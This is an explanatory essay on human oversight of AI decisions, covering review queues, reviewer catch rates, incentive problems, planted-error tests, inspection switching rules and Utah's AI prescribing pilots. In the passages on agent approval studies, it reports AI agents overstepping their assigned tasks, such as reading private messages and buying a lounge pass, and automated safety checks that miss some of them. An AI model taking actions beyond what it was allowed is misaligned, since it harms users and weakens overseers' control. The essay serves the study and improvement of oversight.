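A daily limit of 100 reviews is a simplification, because an agency can let cases wait until the next day. If it sends 120 refusals a day to reviewers who can check 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after 30 working days a new case waits six days. Queues form even when reviewers have enough capacity on average. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, about four cases are waiting or under review when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 when the reviewer is busy 95% of the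 time.

On a social platform, the wait for review itself does harm because people continue to see the post. In the spring of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study which posts to send to reviewers. A 2025 version has the broader title *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*.

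In their model, an AI keeps or removes each post when it arrives and decides whether to queue it for review. The AI bases both decisions only on the type of post, while a reviewer can tell whether the post is harmful. A wrong decision does damage until a reviewer corrects it or people stop looking at the post.

Platforms often send a post to review if its expected harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why this wastes reviewers' time. A type of post that looks harmless on average may include a few very harmful ones, so it can deserve review more than a borderline type whose posts are all about equally harmful. Fixed thresholds also ignore how busy reviewers are, so the queue overflows on some days and reviewers have too little to do on others.

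Their own rule compares the expected loss from leaving a post to the AI with the number of similar posts already waiting for review. The expected loss is the loss per hour under the better automatic decision, multiplied by how long people will look at the post. The number of waiting posts stands in for the delay that one more would cause. The post joins the queue if the expected loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, is larger than that number.

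Suppose that keeping a post would do 2 units of expected harm an hour, removing it would do 3, and people will look at it for 10 hours. The AI keeps the post, at an expected loss of 20 units. With a weight of 0.5, the post goes to review if fewer than 10 similar posts are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with the best performance the available reviewers could achieve. The rule's shortfall grows only with the square root of the longest time that posts stay in view. If a platform relies entirely on AI or entirely on people, the shortfall can grow in direct proportion to that time.

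### How the backlog changes the confidence threshold

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, makes the calculation for a language model that answers questions with the help of experts. For each question, the system sees a confidence level and the length of the experts' queue. It then gives the model's answer or sends the question to an expert. The cost in each round is

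holding cost × cases in the queue + review cost (if it defers) + error cost (if it gives a wrong answer).

The holding cost covers the harm of keeping a case waiting another round. The experts always answer correctly, and the organisation knows all three costs.

Sending a case to an expert costs the price of the review plus the extra delay it causes for everyone. Saketos and colleagues call the total the *marginal cost of deferral*. The system should defer when the expected cost of an error is higher than this, which is the same as deferring when the model's chance of being right is below

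1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ error cost).

They prove that the marginal cost of deferral never falls as the queue gets longer. The confidence needed to skip review therefore falls as the backlog grows. For the benefits agency, with perfect reviewers, an error cost of 500 euros and a review cost of 10, the threshold would change like this:

| Delay cost of adding one more case | Confidence needed to skip review | Refusals still worth deferring |
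|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 98% | Less clear and doubtful |
| 20 euros | 94% | Doubtful only |
| 190 euros | 60% | None |

The delay cost depends on how long the queue is and how fast the reviewers work. In the paper's main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each round of waiting costs 0.03. The reviewers have a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. If no more cases joined the queue, the formula would give a threshold of about 69% for an empty queue and 9% with seven cases waiting. Allowing for later arrivals can only lower these thresholds.

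In a separate simulation, the researchers varied how fast the experts worked. When the chance of finishing a case in each round rose from 20% to 100%, the average confidence threshold below which the system asked for help rose from 27% to 87.5%, and the share of correct responses rose from 77% to 99%. Faster review therefore lets the system ask for help even when it is already fairly confident.

Varying the review threshold with the workload is the best policy for a given number of reviewers, but it is hard to defend to a claimant. Two people with identical files could get different treatment because one applied on a busy Monday. An agency that must treat like cases alike would have to keep the threshold fixed and bring in more staff at busy times, or hold all such cases for longer.

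### Learning only from the cases that people review

The right threshold depends on the model's real accuracy at each confidence level, which nobody knows at the start. People can measure it only on cases that the system sends to experts. When the system gives the model's answer without review, nobody learns whether that answer was right. This *one-sided feedback* can make an early mistake permanent.

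If 10% of the agency's refusals for a new benefit are wrong, there is a 35% chance that the first ten reviews find no errors. A system that estimated the error probability from those reviews alone would set it at zero, stop sending these cases to review, and never collect the evidence that the estimate was wrong. A system that overestimates the error probability keeps sending cases to review, and the results correct the estimate.

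The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, KL-PBD, therefore assumes the worst about answers it has rarely checked. It works as follows:

1. At the start, it sets the model's accuracy at every confidence level to zero.
2. Before each new question, it adds the results of any reviews that the experts have finished. For each confidence level, it then calculates the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the results.
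3. It uses these low estimates and the current queue to calculate the threshold.
4. It defers the question if the low estimate for its confidence level is below the threshold.

The safety margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. With the settings for 100,000 questions, ten correct answers out of ten give an accuracy estimate of 25%, and a hundred out of a hundred give 87%. The algorithm therefore defers many questions to the experts at first, and stops deferring at a given confidence level once they have confirmed enough answers there. A long queue lowers the threshold, so the algorithm also gathers less of this evidence when the experts are busy.

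The researchers tested KL-PBD with simulated experts on school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions, using three small Qwen language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence level. This table shows how much more each method cost over 100,000 questions than the best policy would have if the accuracies were already known. The results are for Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models, and each wrong answer costs 1.

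| Method | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD with a smaller safety margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Takes past results at face value | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the confidence level at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns cautiously but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

The version with the smaller margin had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The standard version was sometimes too cautious. On the harder mathematics, where the confidence level was fairly accurate, it did worse than simply trusting that level. On the medical questions, trusting the confidence level led to high costs, because the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed.

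The method that took past results at face value depended heavily on luck. In one combination, its extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, and the runs that deferred less did worse. Ignoring the queue led to very poor results when experts were slow, but hardly mattered when they finished each case before the next one arrived.

Lykouris and Weng also give extra weight to reviews of unfamiliar posts, but they show that this alone is not enough. A review can correct the AI's decision about one post and improve its later decisions about similar posts, but an ordinary rule for admitting posts to the review queue counts only the correction. Their learning algorithm therefore reserves one priority place in the queue for a post whose type the AI might be misjudging.

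Neither approach replaces random samples of unreviewed decisions, and KL-PBD's guarantees assume that accuracy at each confidence level never changes.

### When the work exceeds the time available

All these methods make better use of reviewers' time, but they can't create more of it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the basic limit as a *throughput condition*:

cases × time per case ≤ reviewer time.

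Each case needs enough time for a review of the required depth. The agency wants 300 reviews of 20 minutes each, which would take 6,000 minutes, but it has only 2,000. If managers insisted on all 300, each would get less than seven minutes, and reviewers would probably miss more errors. The agency would do better to admit that it can't do all the reviews and choose among the alternatives.

An organisation with too few reviewers could slow the system down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the work exceeds that limit, the organisation should delay the AI agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. It should also track how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each, so that it notices overload before a serious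 error gets through.

Delay is useful for a temporary peak. But if the agency held back the 200 less clear refusals it can't review each day, 1,000 people would be waiting after a week, and about 50 of them would be entitled to the money.

Some institutions limit how much people can submit. In 2026 the preprint repository arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Naito proposes a more general cap based on things that are easy to count, such as pages and references, because judging the content would itself use up reviewers' time. This seems reasonable for patent applications, but less so for benefit claims, where people with several employers and an irregular income often have the longest files.

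If each error costs 500 euros, the agency should hire until it can do all 300 reviews. Naito doubts that hiring can keep up where anyone can use AI to produce more submissions. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the overload. These results follow from compound growth, but the growth rates are assumptions, and the problem disappears if capacity grows as fast as the work. Naito also excludes organisations that control their own caseload. A benefits agency partly controls its caseload, because it chooses how many kinds of decision to automate, although it can't choose how many people lose their jobs.

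The agency could also limit what the system decides. Returning doubtful cases to caseworkers would take more staff time than reviewing them. But if a wrongful payment costs 100 euros, paying a doubtful claim automatically is 80 euros cheaper on average than refusing it without review. An agency with no reviewers would save 4,000 euros a day this way, if the law allowed it. Otherwise, the system could request more evidence from those claimants before proposing a refusal.

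The remaining option is to accept the errors in the cases that go unreviewed. With 100 reviews a day, 20.5 wrongful refusals go uncorrected, eight more than the 12.5 if the agency did all 300. After subtracting what the agency saves on reviews, not hiring costs 2,000 euros a day, most of which falls on claimants.

One objection to this approach is that an organisation should set its review capacity according to risk, rather than limit review to the capacity it has. An agency can find the best use for 100 reviews, or for 10, and a well-ordered queue can make a badly understaffed office look efficient. The queue-aware threshold is especially vulnerable to this objection, because if a manager cuts staff, the system defers fewer cases to reviewers and the backlog stays short. The AI Act also requires oversight to be "commensurate" with risk, without reference to how many reviewers an organisation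 has.

The objection applies to setting the budget, but not to deciding what to review on a given day. Reviewers take months to hire and train, and until they arrive someone has to decide which cases to check first. Basing review on risk also doesn't mean reviewing everything, since at 500 euros an error the routine refusals aren't worth a reviewer's time. But the agency shouldn't treat the number of reviewers as fixed. If reviewing the next case in the queue would save 20 euros and cost 10, month after month, the agency has too few reviewers or automates too many decisions. The team that runs the queue can report the saving and cost for that next case, along with the number of worthwhile reviews it skipped, to whoever sets the budget.

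## How many errors does a reviewer catch?

The agency's plans assume that reviewers correct 80% of the wrongful refusals they see. Nobody has measured that figure, and almost everything else in the calculation depends on it. At an error cost of 500 euros, halving the catch rate doubles the break-even error probability and removes more than two thirds of the net gain from review.

| Catch rate | Break-even error probability | Errors corrected in the 300 doubtful and less clear refusals | Net gain a day from those 300 reviews |
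|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 22 | 8,000 euros |
| 40% | 5% | 11 | 2,500 euros |
| 20% | 10% | 5.5 | −250 euros |
| 5% | 40% | 1.4 | about −2,300 euros |

In every row, the agency pays 3,000 euros and would report 300 completed reviews. If reviewers catch fewer than about 7% of errors, even the doubtful refusals aren't worth reviewing.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In experiments with current AI systems, people do accept wrong advice, but at widely varying rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they changed their minds about whether a sample was above a 25% threshold. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, which the study reports as an automation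 bias rate of about 7%. This rate is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts resisted 93% of the AI's errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If an agency's caseworkers distrusted its system in this way, they might reverse correct refusals as well as miss wrongful ones.

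In both experiments, people formed their own view before they saw the AI's, which probably kept the rates down, whereas the agency's caseworkers start from a proposed refusal. The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's suggestions for labelling data were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A benefits system would create the same problem if caseworkers could confirm a refusal with one click but had to write a justification to reverse it.

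The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals can correct for discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from an AI designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in an earlier summary that the professionals followed 55% of the advice.

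EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". But people who ignore good and bad advice equally don't correct the bad advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A single rejection may look reasonable even if the system rejects applicants from one country twice as often as similar applicants from elsewhere. The agency's caseworkers would have the same difficulty, so someone would need to compare refusal rates across groups of claimants.

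### Rare errors and short reviews

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this with a visual search task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in a working breast screening service in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

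Reading a benefits file is different from searching an image, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, the agency's reviewers will catch the smallest share of errors where errors are rarest. If they catch 70% of the errors in routine refusals, an error would have to cost about 1,430 euros, rather than 1,250, to make reviewing those refusals worthwhile. Using one catch rate for all three groups would therefore overstate the value of reviewing routine refusals.

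Reviewers also need enough time, which they don't have when the workload breaks the throughput condition. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promotion also changes an examiner's experience and confidence, but it would be odd if experience alone led to weaker patents.

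A patent examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the application, perhaps because a rejection needs reasons. For a caseworker reviewing proposed refusals, the easy option is to let the refusal stand. In both cases the hurried reviewer does whatever takes the least work, but the resulting mistake helps the patent applicant and hurts the person refused.

Time pressure doesn't always make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts followed wrong advice at a rate of about 7% both with and without time pressure. But when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

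### What people approve when AI agents ask

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, have produced a large amount of data on repeated review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

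Careful reviewers can have high approval rates. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and a perfect reviewer of the agency's routine refusals would approve 99%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. But approval rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

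Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

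At a catch rate of 13.6%, the agency's break-even error probability would be almost 15%. Only the doubtful refusals would be worth reviewing, and reviewers would still miss 13 of the 15 errors among them each day.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check. Still, a low catch rate that falls further over a session fits well with the evidence on rare errors.

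The catch rate was much higher in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed data from 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

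Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, made only 18 decisions, and saw an unauthorised action more than a third of the time. People might also welcome some of the unauthorised actions. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about their travels. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, so 59.6% is only a rough catch rate.

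Yan also tested an automated filter that let eight of the 18 actions through and sent only the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unauthorised actions, but people blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, no more than without the filter.

In a third arrangement, participants wrote their own rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unauthorised actions. Some of this group joined in a later round of recruitment, so assignment was not fully random.

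Review can fail because there are too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. Some users had turned approval off to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Others had approved requests that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

### How developers responded

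On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. A separate model reviews each action that could do real damage and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to prompting the user. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

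Cursor, another maker of programming tools, has introduced a similar check. Gomes and McPeak give much the same reason in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*: people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers' judgement would have added very little, because they rejected only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through. An organisation that puts a person behind an automated check should measure that person's catch rate on the errors that the check misses, because a rate measured on all errors could be much too optimistic.

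In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, Anthropic found that the automated check missed 17%. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says the check could be worse than having someone carefully review every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Why a more reliable system can be harder to oversee

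Even a reviewer who isn't tired may have little reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the more reliable a system is, the more its owner has to pay people to stay vigilant. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

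In their model, the system is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and the employer can't observe it. More effort raises the catch rate, *q*, but costs the reviewer more. The final decision is wrong only if the system makes an error and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of

*p* × (1 − *q*).

The employer can only base pay on whether the final decisions are right. Suppose a careful review costs a caseworker 5 euros' worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, while approving without reading costs nothing and catches none. The agency pays a bonus for each correct final decision. Being careful increases the caseworker's chance of a bonus only when the system is wrong, so it is worth the effort if

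bonus × *p* × 80% ≥ 5 euros.

The bonus would have to be about 21 euros for a doubtful refusal, 125 euros for a less clear one and 625 euros for a routine one. Nearly all routine refusals are correct, so the agency would pay the 625 euros almost every time to prevent an average of 4 euros of harm.

Yin and colleagues prove that, for risk-neutral reviewers and simple bonuses of this kind, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1 ÷ *p*, so halving the error probability doubles the minimum pay. More complicated rules may slow the increase, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

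The result relies on strong assumptions, including that reviewers care only about money and effort and that they know how often the system is wrong. Caseworkers may also care about claimants, and a supervisor can often see whether they opened the file. Caseworkers may also misjudge how often the system is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people overseeing a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

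The agency could also pay only for corrections that turn out to be right. A bonus of 625 euros for each verified correction in the routine group would average 5 euros per case, because corrections are rare. This avoids the paradox because the bonus depends on more than the accuracy of the final decision. But few people would want a job that paid mainly through rare and unpredictable bonuses, and the agency would have to verify every correction to stop caseworkers from reversing sound refusals for the money.

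If reviewers pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, a better system can leave just as many errors after review. Suppose a new model cuts the error probability of the less clear refusals from 5% to 2%, but the catch rate falls from 80% to 50% because reviewers so rarely find anything. With either model, 1% of these refusals are still wrong after review. If reviewers stop checking the new model's refusals altogether, 2% are wrong, twice the rate left after review with the old model.

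This effect has a limit, because a model with an error probability of 0.5% would beat the old arrangement even if nobody reviewed its decisions. The paradox is most serious when errors are rare enough for reviewers to lose interest but harmful enough to be worth catching.

Some field evidence suggests that people make less effort when they have better AI. In an experiment reported in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Harvard's D3 Institute reports that recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to select the AI's recommended candidate automatically.

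Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a related conclusion from an earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An employer who needs human effort may do better to give people more authority over decisions, or to invest less in the AI's reliability. A public agency could hardly defend the second option to the people who would be wrongly refused because of it.

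Wharton's more practical suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Ranking cases by their probability of error also helps reviewers know where to look. A reviewer who sees only doubtful refusals and catches 80% of the errors will find an error in about one of every four files. Over a full day of routine refusals, the same reviewer would usually find none. Concentrating review on the cases most likely to be wrong may therefore raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, as well as the number of errors in the files they review.

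### Green's case against mandatory oversight

If reviewers catch few errors, a law that requires human review might do more harm than good. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. Governments can then adopt systems they would otherwise struggle to justify, and the reviewers get the blame when something goes wrong.

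In the invented agency, for example, if critics objected that 30% of the doubtful refusals are wrong, a minister could reply that a caseworker checks every one. But at a catch rate of 20%, 12 of the 15 errors a day would still get through. Without the caseworkers, the minister might have had to stop the system from proposing these refusals.

Yan's experiment gives some support to the idea that oversight creates false security. Participants in all three arrangements reported high levels of control, even though those who wrote their own rules let through about 60% of the unauthorised actions.

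Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the agency's proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly recommends relying on human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

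Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Whether mandatory oversight protects people or merely reassures them depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which varies from one system to the next.

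Supporters of oversight can reply that it fails mainly when organisations do it badly, and that they could do several things better.

Training is the most obvious improvement, but probably not the strongest. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, though they differ from the public in many ways besides training. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. So a list of the payslips behind a refusal might help a caseworker more than a fluent paragraph defending it.

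Giving reviewers more time should help when they are rushed, but it costs money and doesn't change how rare errors are. Reviewers may also look more carefully if they have the authority to overrule the system. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* quotes Athey's view that it can be worth leaving people in charge, even when the AI would decide better, because "that motivates them to pay attention".

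The most promising change may be to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial read each scan before they looked at the AI's marks. But the reviewer then has to do the whole assessment.

Suppose an independent assessment takes 40 minutes and costs 20 euros instead of 10, but catches 90% of errors. Its break-even error probability would be about 4.4%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary review that catches 80% of errors and 5% for one that catches 40%. For a doubtful refusal, the independent assessment gains 115 euros on average, compared with 110 for an ordinary review at 80% and 50 at 40%. The agency therefore needs to know the catch rate of its ordinary reviews before it can tell whether the extra 20 minutes are worth paying for.

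These replies show that a low catch rate is not inevitable, and that an agency with a bad result has options besides switching off the system. They don't really refute Green, whose proposal already calls for agencies to provide evidence that their oversight works.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The most direct way to get this evidence is to plant errors. The agency takes closed files in which it knows a refusal would be wrong, changes the identifying details, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work as refusals. It then counts how many the reviewers reverse. The software has to remove each planted file after the review so nobody receives a letter about it.

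A small test with 20 planted errors is enough to reveal a serious problem. Reviewers should find about 16 of them if their catch rate is 80%, or 8 if it is 40%. If the agency investigates whenever they find 12 or fewer, it has about a 3% chance of a false alarm when the rate is 80% and a 98% chance of noticing a rate of 40%. The reviews cost 200 euros, plus the work of preparing the files.

A precise estimate takes longer. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 69%. The agency would also need separate tests for doubtful and routine refusals, because the evidence on rare errors suggests that the rates will differ. Five planted files per caseworker would be too few to rank individuals, since the differences in their scores would mostly be due to chance.

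Yin and colleagues prove that planted errors can also solve the payment problem in Bastani and Cachon's model. Suppose 2% of files contain a planted error and a caseworker gets a bonus for each one caught. The bonus has to be at least 5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or 312.50 euros, which averages 5 euros per file. The minimum bonus doesn't depend on how reliable the system is, because the caseworker's chance of earning it now depends on how many errors the agency plants.

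Planting errors in 2% of the routine group would also roughly triple the number of errors that reviewers encounter, which should help them stay alert. If an agency plants errors for one month and then stops, its reviewers will probably become less careful, and the catch rate measured that month will no longer be valid.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Altered output may contain errors that are too obvious. Past corrections include only errors that somebody noticed, so they will tend to make the catch rate look too high. Refusals that claimants overturned on appeal are a better source, because a reviewer may have missed the error the first time. Full reinvestigations of randomly chosen refusals are better still, since they also find errors affecting people who never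 appealed.

Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors, but not which files contain them. Some will respond by reversing more refusals, including correct ones, so the agency should also plant correct refusals and count how many the reviewers reverse.

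## When should review be tightened or relaxed?

The catch rate and the error rate can both change after the agency measures them. Factories have long had written rules for responding to such changes. The US military published a sampling standard called MIL-STD-105 in 1950, and the international standard ISO 2859 grew out of it. Under both, a buyer who receives goods in batches, or *lots*, checks a random sample from each lot and accepts the whole lot if the sample contains few enough defects. *Switching rules* then make inspection stricter or more lenient depending on recent results.

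### The switching rules of ISO 2859

Inspection starts at the normal level. In the 1999 edition of the standard's first part, these events change it:

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | The "switching score" reaches 30, production is steady, and the responsible authority agrees |
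| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
| Tightened to no acceptance at all | Five lots fail under tightened inspection; the supplier must improve before inspection resumes |

The switching score usually rises by 3 for each lot that would also have passed at the next stricter quality level, and otherwise resets to zero. Reaching 30 therefore takes ten such lots in a row. If the sampling plan allows at most one defect, each accepted lot adds 2, so reaching 30 takes fifteen in a row.

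The invented benefits agency could treat each day's 700 routine refusals as a lot and set 1% as the acceptable error rate. The standard's usual plan for a lot of that size is to check 80 cases. The lot passes if the sample contains no more than two errors under normal inspection, or no more than one under tightened inspection. Reduced inspection requires checking only 32 cases.

Suppose the checkers find every error in the sample. If 1% of the refusals are wrong, 95% of days pass, and the agency would switch to tightened inspection by mistake about once in 145 working days. If 4% are wrong, 37% of days pass, and the agency would switch after about three days.

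Deming objected that you can learn little about the rest of a lot from a sample of it. His objection applies less to switching rules, because they use past lots to decide how to treat future ones. In a factory, tightening means that the buyer sends more lots back and the supplier bears the cost, but in a benefits agency it would have to mean reviewing more refusals before they take effect.

Under the rules, two bad lots are enough to tighten inspection, but relaxing it takes at least ten good lots and someone's agreement. Making review much easier to tighten than to relax suits decisions where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary review.

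### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah has applied a similar idea to medicine. On 5 October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Review loosens in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, prescriptions take effect at once and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

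Utah had already tried staged review for prescription renewals, in an agreement with Doctronic. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | New prescriptions for topical acne treatments | 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of about 190 drugs |
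| Physician reviews every case before it takes effect | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later review | Weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In both pilots, the second stage changes the timing of review but not the share of cases reviewed. The state learns the AI's error rate as quickly as before, but patients lose the protection of a doctor who can stop a bad prescription. The third stage also reduces the share of cases reviewed.

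The acne pilot relaxes review sooner, even though a first prescription requires a diagnosis and a renewal doesn't. This is partly because acne treatment errors are likely to do less harm. A badly chosen acne cream will usually irritate the skin, but the renewal list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, and errors with these drugs can be fatal.

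The renewal pilot has other safeguards. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the AI finds conflicting information, it passes the case to a physician. Patients can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers the staged physician review a meaningful safeguard.

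The renewal pilot's weakness is how it moves from one stage to the next. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often the AI and the physician agree, but no passing scores. Each stage ends after a set number of patients, and the review protocol describes no return to an earlier stage if results get worse. The state can add safeguards or end the agreement at any time, so it can tighten review. Under ISO 2859, however, a factory inspector knows in advance which results require tighter inspection.

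Utah's general guidance for such pilots, *Regulatory Relief Process*, comes closer to a switching rule. Under it, companies should publish the date of each stage change and the benchmark results that triggered it. They should also publish how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers, compared with how often those reviewers disagree with each other. Without that comparison, a 5% disagreement rate between the AI and reviewers could mean that the AI is poor or that doctors themselves differ on the question.

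The renewal pilot has also caused a dispute about who decides. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended to the state's AI office that it suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, which means the pilot was still in its first stage more than three months after it was agreed. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. The department's reply is a good answer to fears about patients in the first stage, but it doesn't settle how good the results have to be before the second stage begins.

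### What a clean run can prove

Suppose the acne pilot makes no errors on its first 100 patients. If each decision has an error probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. For 100 cases, that limit is about 3%. A good approximation for the limit is 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

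Reviewers also miss errors, so a run that looks clean may not be. Dividing the limit by the catch rate corrects for this:

| Reviews with no error found | Upper limit if reviewers catch everything | If they catch 80% | If they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
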